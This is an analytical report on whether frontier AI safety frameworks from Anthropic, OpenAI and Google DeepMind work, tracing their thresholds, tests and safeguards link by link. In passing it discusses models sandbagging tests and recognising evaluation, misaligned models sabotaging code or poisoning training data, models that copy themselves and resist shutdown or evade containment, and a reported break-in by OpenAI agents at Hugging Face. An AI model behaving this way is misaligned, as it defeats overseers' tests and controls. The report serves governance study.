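# Do Frontier Safety Frameworks Work as Intended? Their Causal Logic, Link by Link

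## What frontier safety frameworks are and the chain of claims behind them

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which an AI company ties tests for dangerous capabilities to safeguards and to decisions about training and release. The company names abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as guiding an amateur through building a biological weapon. It then describes how it will test for them, what protections such a model must have and, in most frameworks, when it will hold the model back. "Frontier" refers to the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Companies wrote the first frameworks voluntarily, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require something similar.

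METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, proposed the idea in 2023. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were the first leading companies to act on it, and most of the evidence about how frameworks work in practice concerns theirs.

### The three oldest frameworks

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 1.0 took effect on 19 September 2023 and version 3.3, still the newest at the start of July 2026, on 26 May 2026, according to Anthropic's update log (Anthropic, 2026). Early versions relied on AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which were sets of safeguards that grew stricter as models grew more capable. Version 3.0, a complete rewrite from February 2026, separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also removed an earlier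 commitment to pause and introduced the Risk Report, a published assessment of the risks from Anthropic's models and the safeguards on them, due every three to six months.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and the second version, dated 15 April 2025, is now in force. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and "AI self-improvement", meaning AI that speeds up AI research. It defines two levels of ability in each field. A model at the "High" level significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, while a model at the "Critical" level creates a new kind of threat. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

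OpenAI announced in August 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, that it would "evolve" this framework after early evidence that an unreleased model called Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. In late September the company was still working on a framework to codify its new practices, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, and no successor had appeared on its safety news page by 9 November.

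Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, followed with its Frontier Safety Framework. It dates version 1.0 to 17 May 2024 and version 3.1, the latest it listed in late July 2026, to 17 April 2026. The framework centers on Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without added protections. Version 3.1 added Tracked Capability Levels, which are lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. Google was still assessing models against both sets of levels in October 2026, when it published Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

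### What the frameworks have in common

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write frameworks, and four more joined later. By December 2025 twelve companies had published one: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted how many of the twelve documents contained each of nine elements.

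| Element | What it covers | Frameworks (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Levels of ability that would pose severe risk and call for new safeguards | 9 |
| Model weight security | Protection against theft of the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | 11 |
| Deployment mitigations | Limits on access and on the model's behaviour that hinder misuse | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | When the company will stop a release because safeguards are not ready | 9 |
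| Conditions for halting development | When it will stop building the model for the same reason | 8 |
| Full capability elicitation | Testing that does not underestimate what the model can do | 7 |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | When and how often the company tests | 9 |
| Accountability | Internal and external oversight of whether the company follows its policy | 12 |
| Updating | How and when the company revises the policy | 12 |

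Six of the frameworks contain all nine elements: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. The gaps in the others are mostly in the parts that could force a delay. Three frameworks lack capability thresholds, four lack any condition for halting development, and five lack a commitment to full elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do in a test. METR counted written commitments, which may differ from what companies do. It also counted versions of the Anthropic and Google policies that the companies have since replaced, so the figure for halting conditions in particular describes 2025.

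The frameworks also cover similar risks. A threat model describes a path from a model's capability to a specific harm, and the three that METR found most often were help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. Some companies add others, such as large-scale manipulation or models that copy themselves from server to server. Cohere's framework is an exception because it focuses more on risks like malware and discriminatory outputs than on catastrophe.

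### If-then commitments

Most frameworks centre on an if-then commitment: if a model reaches a certain level of ability, called a capability threshold, the company will have certain safeguards in place before going further.

OpenAI's entry for biology illustrates the form. A model reaches the High threshold if it can give a novice (anyone with basic relevant training) meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 offered. OpenAI must then protect the model to a stated security standard, and add safeguards against misuse before releasing it outside the company. A model reaches the Critical threshold if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the full engineering of a biological agent through connected equipment without human involvement. In that case, OpenAI commits to halting further development until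 it has specified safeguards good enough for that level.

The conditional form is meant for risks that do not exist when a policy is written but could emerge quickly, which is how Anthropic (2026) described the original problem in its post introducing version 3.0. A company that builds every protection at once is paying for defences against models that may be years away and guessing what those models will be like, while one that waits for evidence of harm may act too late. An if-then commitment lets a company decide now what it will do and delay the spending until later. People who disagree about when a capability will arrive can also still agree on what should happen if it does.

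An if-then commitment is useful only if the promised response is adequate when the condition is met. Anthropic defined its early safety levels in detail but deliberately left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to fill them in once it knew more. Outsiders have little to hold the company to when it promises safeguards that nobody has yet described.

### The chain of claims

Evaluators of public programmes use the term "theory of change" for the account of how a programme's activities are supposed to produce its intended result. For example, a programme might offer free school breakfasts to raise test scores. For this to work, the food has to reach the schools, the children who need it have to come early enough to eat it, and hunger has to be one of the things holding back their work. Writing the steps out helps an evaluator see why scores failed to rise. If the food never arrived, evaluators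 call it a failure of implementation, and the idea remains untested. If every child ate well but scores stayed flat because hunger was not the obstacle, they call it a failure of theory, which needs a different remedy.

A frontier safety framework also has a theory of change. Written out, it comes to six claims, each of them a link in a chain that runs from a feared harm to a lower risk of it:

1. A severe harm depends on an identifiable capability of an AI model.
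2. A threshold marks the level at which that capability becomes dangerous.
3. Tests show that a model has crossed the threshold, and show it in time to act.
4. Safeguards against the harm exist, and they suffice.
5. If they do not, the company holds the model back.
6. The hold lowers risk in the world, and not only the company's own contribution to it.

The first five claims stay close to the companies' own words. For claim 1, OpenAI tracks a capability only if it can identify a "causal pathway" from it to a severe harm. For claim 2, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes identifying the main foreseeable paths to a harm, then setting the threshold at the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to cause it.

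On claim 3, OpenAI writes that its testing aims to detect the threshold levels it has defined. Google adds "alert thresholds", which are meant to flag a model that might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. In practice, companies often ask whether they can rule out a threshold, which means showing with enough confidence that a model has not reached it, rather than whether the model has clearly crossed it. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that the company tightened its controls on Astra in August 2026 because it could not rule out the threshold. Testing is complicated by the fact that a model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and may deliberately underperform, which they call sandbagging. OpenAI's framework lists sandbagging as a research subject, and Google's October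 report on Gemini 4 Argon has a section on both.

The safeguards in claim 4 include anything that lowers the risk from a capability, such as filters on what users ask and what the model answers, limits on who gets access, security controls, and monitors that watch the model's actions. The risk that remains with these in place is called residual risk, and both companies make release depend on someone judging it low enough. When a model has reached a Critical Capability Level, Google supplements that judgement with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The term comes from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls safety cases for AI training an aspiration and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as the ones in those industries.

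Claim 5 is based on OpenAI's commitment not to deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk, and on Google's rule that it will not release a model externally until the responsible body inside the company has accepted the residual risk. In this report, a "hold" is any pause, delay or restriction of training, release or internal deployment for safety reasons. Internal deployment is a company's own use of a model before or without public release. It matters because some harms can occur without a release. For example, a model that can break into computer systems may do damage from inside the laboratory, so OpenAI requires safeguards against a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, before it uses a High cyber model internally on a large scale.

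Claim 6 is a reconstruction. None of METR's nine elements corresponds to it. Google comes closest when it says that some of its mitigations would protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection", which implies that claim 6 would be false if they didn't. But without claim 6, the first five claims would show only that a company manages its own risks, and the frameworks state a broader purpose. The argument connecting the six claims is also a reconstruction, because the companies mostly describe procedures without explaining why following them would make a catastrophe less likely.

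Each link can be judged in two ways, following the evaluators' distinction between bad theory and bad implementation. A link is sound in principle if it would work when everyone carried it out perfectly. It is practicable if people can carry it out with the methods, time and incentives that exist, and the second judgement also considers whether they have done so. The two judgements often differ. Stopping work on a model that is too dangerous to build is sound in principle as a way of not building it, but whether a company will stop while its competitors carry on depends on its incentives. The difficulty with claim 6 may lie in the theory itself, because a company could hold a model back flawlessly and change very little if another company releases an equally capable one a few weeks later.

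### Anthropic's own theory of change

Anthropic is unusual in having published an explicit theory of change for its framework. In February 2026 it described four mechanisms through which it had hoped the Responsible Scaling Policy would work, which differ from the six claims.

Anthropic wanted an "internal forcing function". If the company cannot launch a model, or even train it, without certain safeguards, its large and growing staff has a strong reason to build them quickly. Anthropic also hoped for a "race to the top", in which other companies would introduce similar policies that would in time become industry standards or inform legislation. It expected its thresholds to create more consensus about risks. When it reached one, it would protect its own models and take the evidence to other companies and governments to persuade them to act too. At the highest thresholds, the necessary defences,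 such as making models robust against misuse by state-level attackers, looked difficult or impossible for one company alone. Anthropic hoped that by then the dangers would be plain and it could coordinate with governments.

Only the forcing function operates within the company. It bears on claim 4 because it gives the company a reason to have safeguards ready by the time a model needs them, and it relies on claim 5 because the prospect of a delayed launch makes staff hurry. It can therefore lower risk even if no hold ever takes place, since fear of a delay can lead a company to finish its safeguards on time. Anthropic counts this mechanism as a success and credits it with the filters it built against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons.

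The other three mechanisms are all meant to make claim 6 true by spreading one company's precautions to all the others. Two of them also depend on claim 3, because only clear evidence that a model has crossed a threshold can persuade a rival or a government. Anthropic considers the results mixed, because other companies adopted similar policies but the consensus largely failed to form and governments have moved slowly.

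Version 3.0 changes the forcing function. Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals that it does not treat as hard commitments but grades itself on in public, and it expects this to create the same kind of pressure. Under the older policy, Anthropic was not supposed to launch a model if a required safeguard was missing. If it misses a Roadmap goal, it has to admit this in a progress report, so the pressure comes from the risk to its reputation. That may be enough, but the success that Anthropic reports came under the older policy.

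### How the links combine

A chain of plausible steps can be much less reliable than any one of them. The chance that every link holds is a product of conditional probabilities:

P(all hold) = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2) × …

Each factor is the chance that a link holds given that the earlier ones have held. For illustration, suppose that claims 1 to 5, which cover the chain up to a company's own decision, are each 90% reliable. If the links are independent, the chance that all five hold is 0.9^5, or about 59%.

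The links are probably not independent, so the chain could hold in anywhere from 50% to 90% of cases, depending on how much their failures overlap. Each of the five links fails in 10% of cases. The chain therefore holds in 50% of cases if no two links ever fail together, and in 90% if all five always fail together.

In real frameworks, some features make failures coincide and others spread them out. Failures coincide when they share a cause. Commercial pressure that shortens testing may also weaken the safeguards and make a developer less likely to pause, and a model disposed to deceive its developers could undermine both a test and a monitor. If the reliability of each link stays the same, this clustering raises the chance that the whole chain holds, because the failures affect fewer models. Trade-offs have the opposite effect. If a safety team has a fixed number of people and moves them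 between testing and safeguards, one link will tend to be weak when the other is strong, and more models will be affected by at least one failure. Under any pattern of dependence, the whole chain cannot be more reliable than its weakest link. If one of the five links holds only half the time, the chain holds at most half the time, even if the other four never fail.

The multiplication is too pessimistic in one respect, because it treats every link as indispensable. Claims 4 and 5 can cover for each other. Adequate safeguards make a hold unnecessary, and if the safeguards are inadequate and the company knows it, a hold still prevents the harm. Suppose again that each works 90% of the time, independently of the other, and that the company always recognises inadequate safeguards. Then at least one of the two works in 99% of cases, and the chance of success through claim 5 rises from 59% to about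 72%. The extra 13 points depend entirely on the company recognising when its safeguards are inadequate. If it wrongly believes they suffice, it sees no reason to hold anything back, and both protections fail.

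## From a feared harm to a capability threshold

In the first two links of the chain, companies use threat modelling, a practice borrowed from computer security and national security, to get from a feared harm to a capability threshold. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, describes the method in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). Analysts start from a catastrophe and ask how AI might help someone cause it, or start from what models can do and ask what harm could follow. Either way, they trace a path from the model to the harm, look for the tasks on which an attacker would need help, and set the threshold at the ability to give that help.

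### Three thresholds and the reasoning behind them

OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity starts from the fear that a single actor could cause a catastrophe by hacking military or industrial systems, or OpenAI's own infrastructure. The scarcity of the most serious attacks limits this risk today. They use new methods or zero-day exploits, which take advantage of flaws that a program's makers do not yet know about, and OpenAI describes them as unpredictable and scarce. A model that could produce such attacks on demand would remove that limit.

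A model can reach the threshold in either of two ways. It can find flaws and develop working zero-day exploits, of every level of severity, in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention. Or, given only a broad goal, it can devise and carry out a new strategy for attacking well-defended targets from start to finish. A model might be good at developing exploits but poor at planning and running an attack, or the reverse.

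The definition leaves a lot to judgement, because OpenAI does not say how many systems are "many" or what makes a system "hardened". A model that needed an engineer's help at one step would not meet the exploit criterion, even though it might be almost as useful to a criminal group that has an engineer. The model would probably still count as High, which covers automated discovery and exploitation of useful flaws.

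Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, sets two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. The lower one concerns known types of weapon and people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree. The upper one concerns new weapons. Anthropic believes the main barrier to these is a shortage of human expertise, so it sets the threshold at the point where a model can "functionally substitute" for the missing expert.

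Footnotes give the rest of the threat model, so a reader who disagrees can see which assumption to dispute. The attacker is a team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. The expert it lacks is one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. With the model, the team could complete every step from designing the agent to spreading it, and the result could be as bad as COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic's baseline for comparison is a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

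Anthropic's threshold for AI research and development (AI R&D) works differently, because automated research does not hurt anyone directly. The fear is that AI would speed up its own development so much that every other danger would arrive before anyone was ready. A model crosses this threshold if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times their cost. Anthropic would also consider it crossed if the pace of AI progress doubled and automation was plausibly a substantial cause.

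Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, which together equal a ninefold increase in scale. At double speed, a year would bring an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). This part of the threshold describes a change in the world rather than a model's ability, and the clearest evidence for it appears only after the acceleration has started.

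### How Google DeepMind draws the same lines

The three companies worry about similar things, but their highest thresholds are not interchangeable.

| Danger | OpenAI (Critical) | Anthropic | Google DeepMind (Critical Capability Levels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the engineering of a biological threat alone | Substitutes for a world-leading specialist on a well-resourced team | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm at severe scale |
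| Cyberattacks | Zero-day exploits in many hardened critical systems, or new attacks from a broad goal | None | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm at severe scale |
| AI research | A superhuman research agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for months | Replaces all research staff, or progress doubles | Has already sped up AI progress substantially, or can do the work of any AI research team at Google at similar cost |

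If AI progress tripled in speed and stayed that fast, it could cross Anthropic's threshold for AI research without meeting OpenAI's speed test. Anthropic's policy has no cybersecurity threshold, although Anthropic lists offensive cyber operations among the four risks it wants regulation to cover.

Google DeepMind defines its misuse levels by the harm that would result. A model reaches the cyber level if its help adds "expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Expected harm is the probability of harm multiplied by its size, so this definition already describes risk. It is closer than OpenAI's to what people care about, but harder for an outsider to check. A set of working exploits could settle a dispute about OpenAI's definition, but settling one about Google's would also require agreement on who the attackers are and how often they would try.

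### What a capability threshold leaves out

The harm that a model can be expected to add through misuse is a sum over all the ways in which someone might misuse it:

Added risk = Σ (actors × attempts per actor × added chance of success per attempt × severity)

The sum runs over scenarios. "Actors" are the people in a scenario who would misuse the model and can get access to it, and the added chance of success is how much the model raises the chance that one attempt succeeds. The formula assumes that the model does not change how often people try. If the model also led more of them to try, the true figure would be higher.

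A capability threshold specifies a scenario, defined by a type of attacker and a size of harm, and how much the model increases the attacker's chance of success in that scenario. It does not specify how many of the model's users are such attackers or how often they act.

Suppose a model has 10 million users, and one in a million of them, or 10 people, would each attempt one mass-casualty attack in a given year. The model raises the chance that an attempt succeeds from 0.1% to 1.1%, and a successful attack kills 10,000 people. The added risk is 10 × 1 × 0.01 × 10,000, or 1,000 expected deaths a year. If the company then grows to ten times as many users with the same mix of intentions, there are 100 would-be attackers, and the added risk is 10,000 expected deaths a year. The model's capability has not changed, so a test of it would give the same result.

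To keep the added risk at 1,000 deaths with 100 million users, the company could accept an improvement of only 0.1 percentage points in the attackers' chances, a tenth of the earlier figure. A fixed capability threshold therefore corresponds to a fixed level of risk only while the number of people who can use the model stays about the same.

Google considers the scale of a release, but mainly once a model has reached one of its capability levels. It treats a model that reaches none of them as acceptable for further development and deployment, because the model should lack the abilities needed to contribute substantially to serious harm. That is reasonable if the model gives attackers almost no help, but much less so if it gives a little help to a very large number of people. In principle, then, a company has good reason to act when a model crosses a well-chosen threshold, but it should be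 less confident that a model below the threshold is safe.

### Harms that no threshold covers

The sum includes scenarios that nobody has thought of, which no threshold can cover. Companies also leave out some dangers they know about. OpenAI sets thresholds for a field only if it passes five tests: the path to harm must be plausible, the relevant capability measurable, the outcome severe, the risk new compared with the tools of 2021, and the damage either immediate or impossible to repair.

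The requirement to measure is a problem because it can exclude poorly understood dangers. OpenAI puts several of these on a separate research list, including nuclear and radiological weapons and models that can copy themselves and resist shutdown. Google has an exploratory threshold for large-scale manipulation, but OpenAI and Anthropic don't list one.

Harm can also come from a combination of modest abilities. If an attack has four steps and an amateur completes each one 10% of the time, the chance of completing all four is 0.1^4, or 1 in 10,000. If a model's help raises the success rate at each step to 30%, the amateur still fails at any given step more often than not, and an evaluator who looked at the steps separately might be unimpressed. But the chance of completing all four rises 81-fold, to 0.3^4, or 81 in 10,000.

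Anthropic's weapons threshold avoids this problem by covering the whole path from design to release. Combinations of capabilities from different fields are harder to catch. A model might fall below the thresholds for both biology and hacking and still be able to help someone deceive a supplier, break into the supplier's ordering system and follow a published method. OpenAI addresses one such combination. It notes that a model rated High in cybersecurity that can also work for long periods without direction might get around the controls meant to contain it, and so weaken OpenAI's defences against every other risk.

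Some harms are not part of any attacker's plan, so a list of deliberate plots would miss them. Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 assesses misaligned models through eight pathways, such as planting hidden weaknesses in code or poisoning the data used to train later models. It excludes sloppy work and honest mistakes. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz objects that ruling out eight pathways does not rule out everything else. His example is the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He accepts that the hack itself could be called intentional, but says that most of the damage around it was incidental, including damage to OpenAI's own training process.

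### Why companies chose capabilities over risk levels

A company could instead state its threshold as a level of risk. It might say that it will not release a model if the release would add more than a certain number of expected deaths a year. Whether a release exceeded this threshold would depend on the number of users, the safeguards and attackers' behaviour. The threshold could also include an allowance for unforeseen scenarios.

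The Frontier Model Forum explains why its members did not begin there. Nuclear engineers can estimate the chance of an accident from the past failure rates of components, but nobody has a comparable record for AI-assisted catastrophes, so any numbers come mostly from expert opinion. Frontier models also have no single defined use, and the frameworks must cover models that do not exist yet. If each of the four terms in the formula is uncertain by a factor of ten either way, and the errors are independent, their product is uncertain by a factor of about 100 either way. The 1,000 expected deaths in the example could be 10 or 100,000.

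Most frameworks therefore use the two kinds of threshold in sequence. Companies first use a capability threshold to identify which models need close attention, then judge whether the residual risk of those models is acceptable. Google asks for a safety case at this second stage. Meta goes further than most by assigning risk levels according to what a model could enable in the kind of release Meta is planning. The Forum also doubts that developers should decide alone how much risk is acceptable, and says the decision needs public debate.

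Any threshold also needs a baseline. If each new model is compared only with what is already available, ten models that each raise an attacker's chances of success by 0.1 percentage points can together raise them by a full point without any one model standing out. The Forum calls this "risk creep". The thresholds above limit this risk by using fixed baselines: OpenAI's is the tools of 2021, Anthropic's for new weapons is the AI models of 2023, and Google's for misuse is a world without generative AI. The protection is incomplete because Google may still consider competitors' models when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

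### The criticism from MIRI

The most direct attack on this approach is *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns of human extinction from advanced AI, published it in a series that represents only the views of its named authors. They reviewed five frameworks from 2023 to 2025, including versions that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since replaced. They argue that the companies identify individual risks when they should estimate the total, and that the frameworks make no allowance for the possibility that the companies missed something.

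Collman and colleagues also doubt that every harm has a smallest set of necessary capabilities, which Google looks for when it sets its levels. Deep practical knowledge of biology might be enough for a model to help someone engineer a pathogen, but so might an exceptional ability to learn new skills, or to plan and delegate. A threshold based on only one of these would miss a model that was dangerous because of another.

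They want companies to publish an estimate of the total risk, the reliability of their safeguards, how much risk they will accept and how they arrived at each figure. They note that NASA often publishes both its estimates of the chance of catastrophic failure and the level at which it would stop. They think even a guess would be useful, because others could criticise it and the company could update it.

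The best defense of capability thresholds is that risk estimates are too speculative to decide when safeguards are required. A company that wants to release a model could cut its estimate of the number of attackers by a factor of ten, and no outsider could prove it wrong. It would have more trouble dismissing a working exploit produced by the model. Capabilities also tend to rise together, so a model that crosses a listed threshold may pose dangers the framework doesn't list. A model that can break into well-defended systems probably has many other capabilities, and strong security or a halt in development would protect against the dangers from all of them.

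Collman and colleagues agree that capabilities are correlated, but they conclude that a model that crosses a listed threshold may also have crossed an unlisted one, and that safeguards designed for the first danger may do nothing about the second. Which side is right depends on the safeguard. Protection against theft covers all of a model's capabilities, but a filter trained on questions about pathogens doesn't address other dangers.

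This reply justifies using capabilities to decide when to act, but not leaving out the estimate, since a company can act on a capability and still say how much danger it thinks remains. Anthropic has moved some way towards this. Since version 3.0 of its policy, each Risk Report has had to assess the remaining risk, both for each threat model and overall, and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. These assessments still use words rather than numbers. The August report rated the risk from misaligned models "low", up from "very low", and Mowshowitz points out that these terms have no strict definition.

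### How Anthropic's thresholds changed in 2026

A threshold can guide a later decision only if it still means the same thing when a model gets close to it. Anthropic has changed its thresholds often enough to test this. Under the policy in force from March 2025, a model reached a threshold called AI R&D-4 if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic wrote that its newest model had not crossed this threshold, but that confidently ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced the threshold. The table shows the new wording and what followed. Version 3.2, in April, changed only matters of oversight.

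| Version | AI R&D threshold | Threshold for new chemical or biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 (24 February) | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one | Significantly helps threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, to cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19 |
| 3.1 (2 April) | Models could replace all research staff, or progress is double the rate expected without significant help from AI | No change |
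| 3.3 (26 May) | No change | Substitutes for scarce human expertise in causing damage comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| 3.4 (8 July) | As in 3.1, but progress must also be double the fastest sustained rate seen before AI gave significant help | No change |

There is a good case that these changes are refinements. The February wording was ambiguous, since doubling researchers' productivity is different from doubling the progress they make, and version 3.1 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) specified progress. The July change fixed a problem created by the April wording. Suppose the fastest sustained progress before AI helped was 10 units a year, progress would now have slowed to 5 without AI, and AI has brought it back up to 10. Under the April text, a company could say that progress had doubled. But the overall trend would not be accelerating, and Anthropic wants this threshold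 to catch the start of runaway self-improvement. The July text requires 20 units a year, roughly what the February text would have required if the rate of 10 came from 2018–2024, so in this respect Anthropic returned to its earlier position.

The retired AI R&D-4 threshold had required Anthropic to make a case that it had dealt with the risks from misaligned models. Version 3.0 still recommends a similar argument for any model with enough access and autonomy to make serious sabotage plausible, even if the model doesn't match a junior researcher.

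The weapons threshold became easier to reach in one respect, because the damage required fell from far worse than COVID-19 to about as bad. But it also became harder to reach, because the model must now stand in for a leading specialist rather than just give significant assistance. Mowshowitz thinks a shortage of experts is a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only that one. A model might help a team in other ways, such as by speeding up work its members already know how to do.

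The case that Anthropic is moving the line rests mostly on timing. Anthropic retired the AI R&D-4 threshold when it was struggling to rule out that its models had reached it. It rewrote the weapons threshold in May, and its August Risk Report then said that its models may give significant uplift to relevant threat actors but do not meet the new definition, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The old threshold required "significant" help, but it also required damage far beyond that of COVID-19, so the models would not necessarily have crossed it. Still, Anthropic tightened the part of the definition that its models were close to meeting.

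The July revision also requires that a continuing trend seem likely to lead to still faster progress, whereas the April version required only that it "could". The August report, as Mowshowitz quotes it, describes the doubling of progress as a potential early warning. Anthropic most fears a year in which effective scale grows by a factor of between a thousand and ten billion. If effective scale normally grows ninefold a year, as in Anthropic's example, a thousandfold increase is about 3.1 years of progress in one. A threshold at two years of progress in one would still be reached first, but the margin is thin, and any revision that delays the warning narrows it.

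Mowshowitz thinks companies should sometimes be able to loosen their rules, because they would otherwise avoid writing strict ones. But he expects that when a model technically crosses a threshold in a way that looks harmless, the company will change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He thinks the bar for changing a rule in response to a pending event should be much higher than it is. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, was more sympathetic to the February rewrite. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI prefers honesty about a company's constraints to commitments the company will not keep, though it worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

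Revisions at other companies have not all raised the thresholds. OpenAI's 2023 definition of Critical, as Collman and colleagues quote it, required exploits "across all software projects", while the current one requires them only in many hardened critical systems. Google DeepMind (2025) sharpened its definitions to focus on the most critical threats, then added its lower Tracked Capability Levels in April 2026.

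The published record cannot show why Anthropic made its changes, and the reasons Anthropic gives are mostly sensible. But whatever the motive, five versions in four and a half months are hard to reconcile with a decision made in advance. Anthropic could make its reasons easier to judge by assessing its current models against each retired definition as well as the new one, and publishing the results. If the models met none of the definitions, the changes in wording would matter much less.

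## Detecting that a model has crossed a threshold

After a company sets a threshold, it must determine whether a model has crossed it. Ruling this out was easier when models failed simple tests. By February 2026, Anthropic could no longer confidently rule it out in either biology or AI research.

### From quick tests to a written judgement

An assessment usually starts with the tests that are easiest to run. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a company first compares the new model with an older one it has already judged safe. It uses benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks that a computer can mark. If the new model scores consistently lower on the biology benchmarks, the company can end its biology assessment there.

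If it doesn't, testers look for a bottleneck, which is a skill that attackers need but lack. For example, if experts believe that amateurs fail to make biological weapons because they lack laboratory skills, testers check whether the model can make up for that. If they find no remaining bottleneck, they run a safe simulation of a large part of the attack and measure how much further people get with the model than without it. Companies don't always follow this order. The Forum notes that a developer might run a human trial early to check that a supposed bottleneck is real.

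The threshold concerns a model's capabilities, which its behavior in any of these tests may understate. Elicitation is the work of getting the model to show what it can do. A model trained to refuse dangerous questions may score badly on a biology test because it declines to answer, so testers have to distinguish refusal from inability. They also have to vary the wording of their questions, since a model may answer one version correctly and another incorrectly.

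Testers can also miss a capability by making too few attempts. Suppose a model produces a working exploit in 5% of attempts. A tester who tries once will probably see a failure, but an attacker who tries 50 times has a 92% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95^50), if the attempts are independent. Anthropic's first policy set elicitation effort at 1% of computing power. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced that figure with a requirement to match the effort it expects from real adversaries. The new standard is better in principle but harder to check, because someone has to guess how hard an adversary would try.

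Expert red-teaming is the next most expensive method. A specialist questions the model at length to try to get dangerous help from it. A virologist may notice when a fluent answer leaves out a crucial step, while an automated marker could miss the omission. But specialists are poor judges of what an amateur could do with the same answer, because they fill in gaps without noticing. Human trials avoid this problem by giving some amateurs the model and others only the internet. These trials provide the most direct evidence but take the longest.

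Someone then has to weigh this evidence in writing. Anthropic used to specify in advance which tests would decide whether a model had crossed a threshold. Since October 2024 it has relied on an overall argument instead. Its reasons are that fixed tests can miss new risks or set off needless alarms, and that its most accurate tests change too often for its board to approve each one. These reasons are sensible, but the change makes it hard for outsiders to know before testing starts what result would count as crossing the threshold.

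### How much a clean result proves

Easy tests are better at ruling out a dangerous capability than at confirming one. Anyone who can guide the construction of a biological weapon knows a lot of biology, so a model that fails a biology exam almost certainly cannot do it. But most people who pass biology exams could not build such a weapon, so a model's high marks are little evidence that it could guide someone in building one.

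How much a company can learn from a more demanding test depends on how often the test is wrong and on what the company believed beforehand. Suppose a company thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has crossed a threshold. Its test flags 80% of models that have crossed and 10% of those that have not. Out of 1,000 such models, 300 have crossed, and the test misses 60 of them. It clears 630 of the other 700. Of the 690 models with clean results, 60, or about 9%, have crossed.

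If the test detects only half of the crossings, it misses 150, and the chance that a cleared model has crossed rises to about 19%. The table also includes an easy test, which flags nearly every dangerous model but also most harmless ones.

| Test | Crossings detected | False alarms | Chance of a crossing after a clean result | Chance of a crossing after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demanding | 80% | 10% | 9% | 77% |
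| Demanding, with poor elicitation | 50% | 10% | 19% | 68% |
| Easy | 99% | 80% | 2% | 35% |

An alarm from the easy test raises the company's estimate of the probability that the model has crossed the threshold only from 30% to 35%. A clean result would be very reassuring, but models stop producing clean results on easy tests as they improve.

The starting estimate of 30% can also change. If the company starts from 60% because the previous model was already close to the threshold, a clean result on the best of the demanding tests still leaves a 25% chance that the new model has crossed it. A company can therefore become unable to rule out a crossing even if its tests are as good as before.

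A second test with the same error rates would help a great deal if its errors were independent of the first test's. If the chance that the model has crossed the threshold again starts at 30%, two clean results would lower it to about 2%. If both tests miss the same models because the same team failed to elicit their full capabilities, the chance stays near 9%.

Nobody knows the detection rate of any of these tests. To measure it, a company would need a set of models it already knew had crossed the threshold.

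### Biology's "zone of ambiguity"

In February 2026, Anthropic said it was in a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic looked for better evidence, partly by supporting "an extensive wet-lab trial", in which people do real laboratory work, but found the results ambiguous too.

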